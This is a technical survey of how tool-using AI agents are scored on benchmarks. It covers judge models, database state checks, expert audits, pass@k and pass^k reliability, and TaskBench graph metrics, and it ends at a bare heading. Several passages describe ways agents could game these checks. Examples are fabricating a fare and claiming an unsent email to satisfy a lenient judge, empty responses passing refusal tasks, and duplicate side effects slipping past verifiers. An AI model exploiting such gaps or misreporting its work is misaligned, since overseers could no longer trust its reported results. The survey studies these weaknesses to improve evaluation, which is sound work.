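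In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a user planning an animal-rights event asks for a book and a random word that symbolises unity and empathy. AnyTool first finds a book but no word. After a retry, it returns "transcendental", with the explanation that the word might be seen as relevant to unity and empathy in a broader sense. The run ends there, so GPT-4 apparently accepted the answer, though a stricter judge might have rejected it.

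### A new judge and a new ranking

Changing the judge can change which agent comes first. Guo and colleagues collected a set of StableToolBench runs in February 2024 and scored them with GPT-4 Turbo Preview. In May, they scored what appear to be the same runs with a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo. These are the average pass rates with tree search:

| Agent's model | February judge | May judge |
|---|---|---|
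| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 73.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 version | 69.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 69.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 68.1% | 63.0% |

The last-placed agent moved to first and the first-placed agent to third. The project's code page, THUNLP-MT's *StableToolBench* (2024), explains that the maintainers replaced the earlier judge because it could give unstable evaluations. Yet each average in the table had a reported spread of only about one point over three rounds of judging. Asking the same judge again measures its random variation but not its consistent biases. (Nor does it capture variation in the agent, which requires repeated runs.)

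Software errors can affect pass rates as much as the judge does. In September 2024, THUNLP-MT fixed a problem in the code that ran ToolLLaMA, the open model that Qin and colleagues had trained on ToolBench. ToolLLaMA's average pass rate with the single-path method rose from 33.9% to 48.2%.

The published scoring rule also seems to contain a mistake. The original StableToolBench paper gives 1 point for a solved answer, 0.5 for an unsolved one and 0 for an unsure one. The last two values are almost certainly swapped, because it makes little sense to reward a clear failure more than a doubtful case. ToolLLaMA later scored exactly zero on one group, which under the printed rule would require the judge to be unsure about every answer. In the February re-test, the judge was unsure about only 5% to 11% of answers. Even with the values corrected, the solvable pass rate isn't strictly a share of tasks,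 because unsure answers earn half a point.

The 2025 paper shows that a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing the judge and scoring rule behind it. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o judge runs that ToolBench's developers had released. On one group of tasks, ToolLLaMA scored 5.1% with the single-path method and 7.4% with tree search, compared with the 25.0% and 57.0% that ToolBench had reported. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o is a much stricter judge than GPT-3.5, which probably explains part of the difference. The new score also gives no credit for unsolvable tasks, which had contributed heavily to ToolBench's pass rates.

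### Judging only the final answer

In a 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues introduce another score, Final Answer Completeness, for which the judge sees only the request and the agent's final answer. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters as the judge. On the 77 answers with human labels, it agreed with each of two annotators 88.3% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.2% of the time. Developers can keep their own copy of this judge, so a company can't update or withdraw the model they use.

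The completeness score measures whether an answer makes a genuine attempt at every part of the request, which is narrower than success. Under the labelling instructions, the judge should not be too harsh and should assume that the information is accurate unless it contains a severe factual error. GPT-4o with tree search scored 45.3% on completeness but had a solvable pass rate of 30.9%. The score's name on the project's code page, "Final-Answer-Correctness", is misleading because the judge has no tool results to check the answer against.

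An agent could therefore satisfy these instructions by inventing a fare and a forecast for the trip to Rome and claiming to have emailed them, while one that found the real ones but admitted that the email had failed would probably not satisfy them.

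## Pass rate decided by programmed checks

A program can test things that a judge reading only the final answer can't, such as whether an email went out and what price it contained. It also returns the same result every time it checks the same run. But pass rates from programmed checks, like those from judge models, aren't interchangeable, because the programs test different things.

### What a program can count as a pass

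Suppose an agent working on the flight to Rome makes one copying error but gets everything else right. The flight search returns a fare of €120 and the converter returns 1,380 kroner, but the agent's email gives the price as 1,830 kroner.

The weakest criterion in common use is that the calls run without an error. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied it in *m&m's* to 882 tasks that chain image, audio and text tools. They say it measures whether a plan can run, not whether it is correct. GPT-4's plans ran 97.7% of the time, but its choice of tools had an F1 of only 88.5 against the reference plans. When a program pointed out invalid steps, the share of Llama-2-13B's plans that ran rose from 38% to 68%, but the F1 for its choice of tools fell from 42 to 39.

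*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) instead requires a finished itinerary to meet every constraint. Eight constraints are common sense, such as not repeating a restaurant and not inventing information that the tools didn't supply. The others come from the user, such as a budget or a refusal to fly. Any itinerary that meets them all passes, however much it differs from the reference plan. If an agent meets each of eleven constraints 95% of the time, independently, it meets all eleven only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). *TravelPlanner* therefore also reports a micro pass rate, the share of individual constraints met, which would be 95% for this agent. GPT-4's final pass rate in 2024 was 0.6%. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) still uses the same definition.

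*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) simulates customer-service conversations in 25 domains. A conversation passes only if the agent makes every reference call, supplies every reference argument and obtains exactly the same tool outputs. Extra calls don't count against it, because the criterion uses recall and not precision.

The fourth criterion is a correct final state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores runs this way, as do its successor, τ²-Bench, and BFCL in its longer conversations.

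| Benchmark | A run passes if | The run with the wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| m&m's | Every call runs without an error | Passes |
| TravelPlanner | The result meets all the constraints | Fails if a constraint covers the price |
| T1-Bench | It reproduces all the reference calls, arguments and outputs | Fails, because the email's text is an argument |
| τ-bench, τ²-Bench, BFCL conversations | The final state is correct | Fails if the check covers the price, passes if it covers only the address |

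An exact comparison of arguments would also fail a correct email that used different words than the reference answer. This hardly matters for a hotel booking, where the arguments are mostly names, codes and dates, but it makes the criterion a poor fit for tasks with free text.

### Comparing final states

τ-bench has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written company policy and a set of tools that read or change a database. The check works as follows:

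1. A program applies the reference solution's changes to the starting database, which gives the goal state.
2. It restores the starting database, and the agent talks to the customer and calls tools.
3. When the conversation ends, it compares the agent's database with the goal state.
4. If the customer needed certain information, it also searches the agent's messages for the required text.

The run scores 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must record the return in the database, make no other change, and include "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. It can look up orders in any sequence and any number of times, because reading doesn't change the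 database.

The method depends on each task having only one correct final state. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with low success rates. In the Rome example, a request to *book* the cheapest flight would have one correct final state only if no two flights tied for the lowest price.

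A run can also reach the correct final state while breaking the policy. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent might return the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which leaves the database the same as if it had asked. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says that τ-bench's comparison provides unambiguous criteria for success. The criteria are unambiguous in the sense that anyone who runs the program on the same database will get the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong.

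### Passing by doing nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the goal state is the same as the starting state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns an empty response also passes these tasks. It would score 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent that printed the whole database would also pass a few tasks that only require some text, and would score 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks.

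These baselines change the meaning of published scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports airline scores of 56% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30% for GPT-5, 22% for o4-mini and 20% for o3. The last three scored lower than an empty agent, which does nothing. They may still have completed tasks that required a change to the database, which the empty agent never could. The total score doesn't show this, but reporting the 19 airline tasks that an empty agent passes separately from the other 31 would.

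Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It separates task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question, from outcome validity, meaning that the verdict is positive if and only if the agent solved the task. For state checks, it has three items:

- The reference covers every final state that a successful agent could reach.
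- The check covers what should stay the same as well as what should change.
- Trivial or random changes are unlikely to produce the correct state.

τ-bench satisfied the first two items and failed the third. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. The checklist also asks developers to publish the score of a trivial agent. Of the ten, only GAIA came with one, the score of a search engine.

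### Changes that nobody asked for

Comparing the whole database catches any unrequested change that remains at the end. If an agent changes the right flight but also cancels another customer's, the final state won't match the expected one. Some benchmarks check only the parts of the state that the task should change, so an agent could do damage elsewhere and still pass. Zhu and colleagues list OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, among these.

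AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, checks agents' work with unit tests, small programs that each test one condition. One task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed, whether existing requests stayed intact, and whether each new request matches an expected share. An agent can therefore vary details that don't matter and still pass, but not if it edits or deletes old requests.

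Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, checked these tests by planting errors in correct solutions to 48 tasks, three versions each of 16 templates. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing work or a wrong value. Abrich then repeated the last change in each correct run. The tests rejected nine of these runs and passed 39. In 33 of the 39, the app's counters registered no additional change, so the repeat was probably harmless. The other six contained real errors. Three runs asked a coworker for the same money twice, and three added the same song to a queue twice. The tests matched the new payment requests to coworkers but didn't count them.

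Adding a count fixed this. A test that required exactly one new request per coworker who still owed money, and a similar test for songs, rejected all six faulty runs and passed the six correct ones. A test for the flight task could likewise require exactly one new email, so an agent couldn't pass by sending five copies. But a count catches only the side effect the test's author had in mind. In one older run on the song task, the agent also started playing music and still passed both the original and the improved tests.

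A benchmark can also miss side effects it checks for if the evidence is erased before the check runs. WorkArena tests agents on web forms, where a script in the page sets a flag if the agent edits a field outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. Abrich filled an extra field in 36 completed runs, and all of them passed when the check ran only once, after submission.

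These counts don't show how often agents exploit such gaps, because Abrich chose the errors after reading the code of the checks. In AppWorld's published baseline runs from 2024, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same request twice, but all 29 failed anyway, so the gap didn't inflate those scores. The gap could matter more in training, because three training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests and so wouldn't penalize the duplicate request.

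*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) uses a broader check that compares data, permissions and settings before and after each run. The researchers first planted known damage to confirm that the comparison would detect it. They record task success separately from damage, so a run can count as both successful and harmful. Their main score measures the data that an agent wrongly destroyed or altered and a recovery procedure couldn't restore. A comparison this broad needs exceptions for things that legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and damage could go unnoticed wherever an exception applies.

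### Official verdicts and expert judgments

Planted errors show which mistakes a check can make, but not how often it makes them on real runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) estimated how often checks err by comparing official verdicts with expert judgments on 496 runs. Two of the four benchmarks it covered, BFCL v4 and the shop tasks of τ²-Bench, rely mainly on programmed checks. The other two, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, use judge models and test agents on large collections of tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software.

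Three experts reviewed the full traces, including the user's request, the tool calls and results, the changes to the environment and the final answer. They judged whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted, and resolved disagreements through adjudication. The work took 89 hours in total.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Runs | Wrong verdicts, according to the experts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
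| τ²-Bench, shop tasks | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 90.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 87.0% |
| BFCL v4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 80.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 69.0% |

(The published agreement figures are rounded, so they differ slightly from what the counts imply.)

Programmed checks were not clearly more reliable than judge models. The experts rejected 51 of 312 verdicts (16%) on benchmarks scored by programmed checks and 41 of 184 (22%) on those scored by judge models. With samples of this size, the difference could be due to chance, and the tasks also differed.

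The program wrongly failed some agents for harmless differences. In a set of 50 BFCL conversations, it marked 25 runs as failures, 20 of them because the state didn't match the reference. Some of those agents had left out a required action. Others had differed only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. In some of these runs, the program had stopped the agent before it could correct a mistake.

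On τ²-Bench, eight of the 11 wrong verdicts were too strict and three were too lenient. These errors partly cancel out, so the official score was only five tasks, or 4.5 percentage points, lower than the experts' score. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the other three benchmarks. On BFCL, the experts' score would be 20 points higher than the official one if all 40 wrong verdicts were too strict, and the same if they were evenly split.

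In one of the strict cases, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 and left the database in the right state. It failed because the program searched its messages for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. (The audit lists this among the shop tasks, but it evidently comes from the airline set.)

One of the lenient cases is less convincing. A customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without making the returns. The run passed because the goal state was the same as the starting state, which means the reference solution didn't make the returns either. The benchmark's developers may have had a reason for this under the shop's policy, in which case the experts could have been wrong.

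The experts could have misjudged some runs. Their 89 hours average about 11 minutes per run, so if all three experts read every trace, each spent less than four minutes on it. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often the experts disagreed or how they selected the 200 BFCL tasks. They also tested only one model on each benchmark, and a model that makes different mistakes could produce a different error rate. The overall figure of 18.5% wrong verdicts is best read as a rough estimate.

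The same model's score on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 runs. The benchmark's judge model writes new grading criteria for each task on every run, so the variation could come from the agent, the criteria or both, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which tries to combine the strengths of programs and judge models. After each turn, programs test specific facts, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains an event. A judge model can then assess qualities such as clear communication, but it can't overrule a failed test. If a call fails, the agent may read the error message and try again. The benchmark records successes after such repairs separately.

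The researchers ran six models on 70 tasks and had experts judge the traces. The experts agreed with the benchmark on 401 of the 420 runs, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, the experts passed a run that the benchmark had failed.

This result is good but less impressive than it looks, because the experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, and a program that passed every run would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The stronger evidence is that Tool-Veritas rejected all 55 runs the experts considered failures. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the other four benchmarks is not like for like, because the tasks and models differ. They also designed both the tasks and the checks, so other researchers might find errors they overlooked.

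The 19 errors weren't spread evenly across the models:

| Model | Benchmark's passes, out of 70 | Experts' passes, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-4o mini by eight tasks, or 11 percentage points, in the benchmark's scoring. In the experts' scoring, it won by only two tasks and tied with MiniMax-M3. A check that agrees with experts 95.5% of the time can still exaggerate the gap between two models if it rejects one model's valid solutions more often. At least 17 of the 19 errors came from the programmed tests rather than the judge, since only two runs passed all the tests and then failed overall.

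### How far label errors limit current scores

T1-Bench has scores for some fairly recent models. Winata and colleagues ran each conversation three times.

| Model | Passes at least one of three runs | Passes all three | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3% | 41.1% | 4.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 34.5% | 4.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.7% | 34.3% | 4.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 4.81 |
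| GPT-5.4 Nano | 20.4% | 7.2% | 4.38 |

The helpfulness marks come from a judge model, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost full marks even though it passed all three runs on only about a third of the conversations. Either the judge's marks are too high or the pass criterion fails many good conversations, or both. Winata and colleagues had people rate 60 conversations for helpfulness and coherence, but not for whether the agent had completed the task. Without an audit like the one of τ²-Bench, it is unclear how many failures are real. The top ranking also warrants some caution, because another Gemma 4 model played the customer in every conversation, which may have made things easier for the Gemma agents.

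*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much errors in τ-bench's airline tasks affect pass rates. The study examined the traces of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference solution conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. On average, the models succeeded in five out of five runs 20.8% of the time across all 50 tasks and 40.0% of the time on the 25 tasks without errors.

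These averages imply that the models succeeded consistently on only 1.6% of the flawed tasks. An agent that never failed a sound task but only matched this rate on the flawed ones would have scored about 51%, and a reader could easily have thought it mediocre.

The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed. Removing the hardest tasks from any test raises the average score, even if nothing is wrong with those tasks. But the researchers checked each task by hand, so most of the errors are probably real.

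Zhu and colleagues had missed this problem when they applied the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to τ-bench. They gave the benchmark full marks for verifying its reference solutions and for making sure that agents could solve its tasks. They based those marks on the developers' description of their checks, which could show that the developers had looked for errors but not that they had found them all.

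Developers have since repaired dozens of invalid tasks in a revised version, τ-Bench Verified, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026). For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark in the same style, the researchers replayed the reference solutions automatically and reviewed all 580 tasks by hand. They found that 101 tasks (17%) needed correction. They then had a person attempt some of the tasks that every model had failed, to confirm that they could be solved.

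Even with correct labels, a pass rate treats all failures alike. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 of the sound airline tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores for consistent success, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

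## Success over repeated runs

Even if every verdict is correct, one run per task shows only whether the agent succeeded that time. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 attempted the same 32 test cases five times. It passed 15 in all five runs and failed one in all five, but its results on the other 16 varied. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of its combinations of agent configuration and task finished in some runs but not others.

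The overall pass rate changes from run to run too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. A single agent's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even with the temperature set to 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

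### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures use repeated runs. Pass@k, which comes from code generation, is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent completes a task with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Benchmarks average these values over all tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate.

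Since p is unknown, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Across all possible groups of k runs from the n, the formulas give the share with at least one success and the share with only successes.

Suppose k is 4 and an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at the flight task. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains a success and pass@4 is 1. Fifteen groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15 / 70, or about 0.21. This pass^4 estimate is rough, because one more success would have raised it to 0.50 and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.07.

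Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that raising the observed pass rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because it in effect allows the same run to count more than once. With six successes in eight runs, this method gives a pass^4 of (6/8)⁴ = 0.32. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the true pass^4 is 0.0625, but the method gives 0.112 on average with eight runs.

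### The same pass rate, different reliability

A pass rate doesn't determine either measure. Compare two agents that each have a pass rate of 50%:

| | Always passes half the tasks, never passes the rest | Passes every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@4 | 50% | 93.75% |
| Pass^4 | 50% | 6.25% |

Pass@k suits a user who can check the result and try again, such as a programmer with a good set of tests. Failed attempts must also do no lasting harm. A user can repeat a flight search, but can't take back an email with the wrong price.

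Pass^k suits an agent that works unattended and has to handle the same request correctly every time, such as a customer-service agent that processes refunds. It doesn't measure the chance of completing k *different* tasks in a row. If each task comes up only once, both agents in the table will fail about half of them, as the pass rate already shows. The first agent is still easier to manage, because a developer can identify the tasks it fails and send them to a person.

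### From τ-bench to current models

In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks but had a pass^8 below 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if the agent had the same chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had always passed the same tasks. The agent was therefore reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

More recent models can still be inconsistent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark with 507 tasks from five fictional businesses, including a shop, a hotel-booking company and a car insurer. The agent talks to a simulated user, follows company policy and changes records. To pass a task, it must satisfy a state check, and on 30 tasks a judge model must also approve its final message. The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on every task. The next table shows six of them,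 with pass^20 calculated from the number of tasks each model passed in all 20 runs.

| Model | Pass rate | Pass@20 | Pass^20 | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 334 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 358 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 408 |
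| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% | 415 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass rate, but the number of tasks passed in every run is more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra. It would be the better choice for unattended work on tasks like these. Kimi-K3 would be better for a user who can check the results and retry, since it passed all but 31 tasks at least once. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks in every run, but at least 116 of those are possible, because Kimi-K3 passed them at least once.

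(The published pass^20 figures mostly use the shortcut, which gives Kimi-K3 17.6%. Li and colleagues chose it because the unbiased formula gives no credit for a task with fewer than 20 successes. Their figure for Claude Opus 5 matches the unbiased formula, however, so the published figures aren't quite comparable.)

Twenty successes out of 20 don't prove that an agent will always succeed. An agent that fails a task 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing it 20 times in a row. Pass^20 is also sensitive to rare faults outside the agent. Li and colleagues count server errors as failures, so if such errors caused 1% of runs to fail, an otherwise perfect agent's pass^20 would be only 82%.

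Training can make an agent more consistent without greatly extending the range of tasks it can do. Li and colleagues used Thinkingbox's verdicts as rewards to train Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks, which raised its pass rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the original and trained models and found no statistically significant difference in pass@5 and almost no difference in pass@20. They suggest that the training mainly raised the chance of success on tasks the original model could already complete sometimes.

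Other kinds of agent show similar gaps. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for Agent S3, which operates a computer using GPT-5. The gap can also vary with the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, reports that GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal on one group of tasks, so the model must have passed each of those tasks either three times or not at all.

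*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes measuring outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that passed. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes half the time, so an agent that fails every run has perfect consistency.

This score is easy to misread without the pass rate. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard based on 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults, includes one agent with a pass rate of 73.8% and a consistency of 0.46, and another with 32.1% and 0.69. The second agent's results are more predictable, but mostly because it fails so often. Algebra gives a way to combine the two scores:

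pass^2 ≈ pass rate − (1 − consistency) / 4

This comes to about 60% for the first agent and 24% for the second, so the first is much more likely to complete the same task twice. (The approximation uses the shortcut for pass^2, so both figures may be slightly high.)

### Sampling error in a pass rate

A benchmark's tasks are usually a sample of the tasks that an agent might face. If an agent passes 50 of 100 independent tasks with one run each, the standard error of its pass rate is

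√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 60%. With only 50 tasks, as in τ-bench's airline set, the standard error is about seven points.

Repeated runs reduce only part of this error. Milletarì and Kundu separate the variation between tasks from the variation between runs of the same task. With M tasks and N runs of each,

standard error = √((V + W / N) / M)

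Here V is the variance of the true success probability p across tasks, and W is the average of p × (1 − p), which measures how much results vary from run to run. More runs shrink W / N but leave V unchanged. The next table assumes that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
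| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |

With 100 tasks, the standard error can't fall below 2.9 points, however many times the agent repeats them. Repetition doesn't reduce the error at all if the agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. If it has a 50% chance of passing each task, repeating a task is as informative as adding a new one.

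Counting every run as a separate task makes a result look far too precise. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gave 2.5. Tasks built from the same template cause a similar problem because they usually add less information than unrelated ones.

The error also depends on which tasks the estimate is meant to cover. If a developer wants to know only how an agent performs on the benchmark's own tasks, enough repeated runs can make the error as small as desired. Milletarì and Kundu report that training raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate on Thinkingbox's 104 booking tasks by 9.3 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Run-to-run variation alone would produce an error of about that size, so the reported error applies to those 104 tasks. The gain on new booking tasks is more uncertain.

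### What changes between runs

An agent may fail a second run because it made a different choice, or because something around it changed. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated user, so much of the variation in τ-bench may have started with the user's wording. Thinkingbox also lets the wording vary, and Li and colleagues describe their results as a test over a range of conversations rather than repetitions of one fixed dialogue. But in a sample of 15,000 conversations, 39% contained nothing from the simulated user after the fixed opening request, so the user's wording couldn't have caused any variation in those.

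Repeated runs with one simulated user don't measure how the choice of user affects the score. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with seven different models playing the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% overall, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the shop tasks alone. They ran each task only once with each user model, so some of this spread is noise. But chance alone would typically produce a range of at most about six points in the overall average, so the choice of user almost certainly affected the score.

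Some of the simulated users broke their instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. Giving information early changed the pass rate by only about four points on average, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs, so it was getting credit for a slightly easier task.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that the success rate of a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's shop tasks differed by nearly nine points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4.5 played the user. The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where a GPT-5.5 agent's scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the models that played the user.

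Researchers can isolate the other sources of variation by changing one thing at a time. Judging the same trace repeatedly isolates the judge's random variation, and reusing stored tool results, as StableToolBench does, removes variation in the tools. To separate the agent's variation from the simulated user's, researchers can run the agent several times with each of several user models, then compare the variation among runs with the same user model to the variation between user models. AgentLens attributed 60.5% of the variation in its overall quality score to whether the agent reached a verified final state, and much less to changes in the judge's marks.

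## Comparing a plan with a reference dependency graph

*TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) scores plans by comparing them with reference graphs. It appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, and later benchmarks have reused its tools and scores.

### Starting from the answer

Shen and colleagues chose each plan first and then had a model write a request to fit it:

1. They drew a tool graph for each of three collections: 23 AI models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 40 multimedia tools, and 40 daily-life services such as shopping and travel. In the first two graphs, an arrow joins two tools if one produces the type of input that the other takes. In the third, it means only that one can come after the other.
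2. A program sampled a small piece of a graph, with one to ten tools. The piece could be a single tool, a chain or a branching graph, in which a tool may need several others or supply several others.
3. GPT-4 wrote a user request that called for those tools and arrows, and filled in the arguments. The researchers call this step back-instruct.
4. A rule-based program and GPT-4 checked that the result matched the sampled piece, and human experts revised and filtered the rest. Between 60% and 63% of the samples survived.
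5. The model being tested reads the request and the descriptions of all the tools, but doesn't see the tool graph. It writes out its own steps, tools, arguments and arrows.

The arrows seem to help GPT-4 write more natural requests. Three experts gave requests written with the arrows an average of 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.44 for requests written from the tools alone.

A random piece of a tool graph may not match anything a person would want. One request asks for the sentiment of a sentence praising a training video, then a longer version of the sentence, then the video's address and a faster playback speed. Shen and colleagues checked 148 samples and found errors in 18 (12%), including impractical requests like this one.

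Some of the errors are in the reference plans, and these can penalise good answers. In one sample, the user wants to find articles about climate change, analyse their sentiment and translate any that aren't in English. The reference plan sends the translator the sentiment results instead of the articles. A model that sensibly translated the articles before analysing them would match none of the reference plan's arrows, even though it chose all the right tools.

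### Node F1, edge F1 and edit distance

TaskBench compares the two graphs in three ways:

- Node F1 is the F1 score between the predicted tools and the reference tools.
- Edge F1 is the F1 score between the predicted arrows and the reference arrows. An arrow counts as correct only if the tools at both ends match.
- Normalised edit distance applies to chains. It is the number of changes needed to turn the predicted chain into the reference chain, scaled by length, so lower is better. If each insertion, deletion or replacement counts as one change, ACBD is two changes away from ABCD, or 2 / 4 = 0.5.

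Matching tools by name works because each tool appears only once in a TaskBench plan. A request to compare flights from two airports would use the same search tool twice, so scoring the plan would require a rule for telling the two searches apart.

GPT-4 had the best overall scores of the models that Shen and colleagues tested. The results are now history, but they show how the measures behave (in per cent):

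| Tools | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Edge F1, chains | Edge F1, branching graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 81.54 | 54.70 | 55.73 | 56.39 |
| Multimedia | 90.90 | 69.27 | 69.29 | 71.64 |
| Daily life | 96.91 | 80.53 | 83.47 | 42.01 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that understanding how tools relate is harder than identifying them. However, part of the gap between the tool and arrow scores arises because an arrow can only be right if both of its tools are. A model that gets each tool right 82% of the time, independently, gets both ends of an arrow right only 67% of the time, even if it never misjudges a dependency. For the Hugging Face tools, this accounts for roughly half of the gap.

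Some mismatches with the reference graph may not be mistakes. Shen and colleagues manually reviewed 50 of GPT-4's predictions and found two dependency errors, three argument errors and no missing tools. Yet across 6,281 requests, GPT-4 reproduced the whole reference graph only 67% of the time (96% with one tool, 60% with three and 39% with six). At that rate, about 16 of the 50 predictions should have differed from the reference. Unless the 50 were unusually easy, the reviewers must have accepted many plans that an exact comparison would reject.

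Other benchmarks give arrows less weight. In m&m's, Ma and colleagues' main scores for plans cover the set of tools, the argument names and whether the calls run. They report edge F1 and edit distance only in an appendix.

### A tool graph that allows every order

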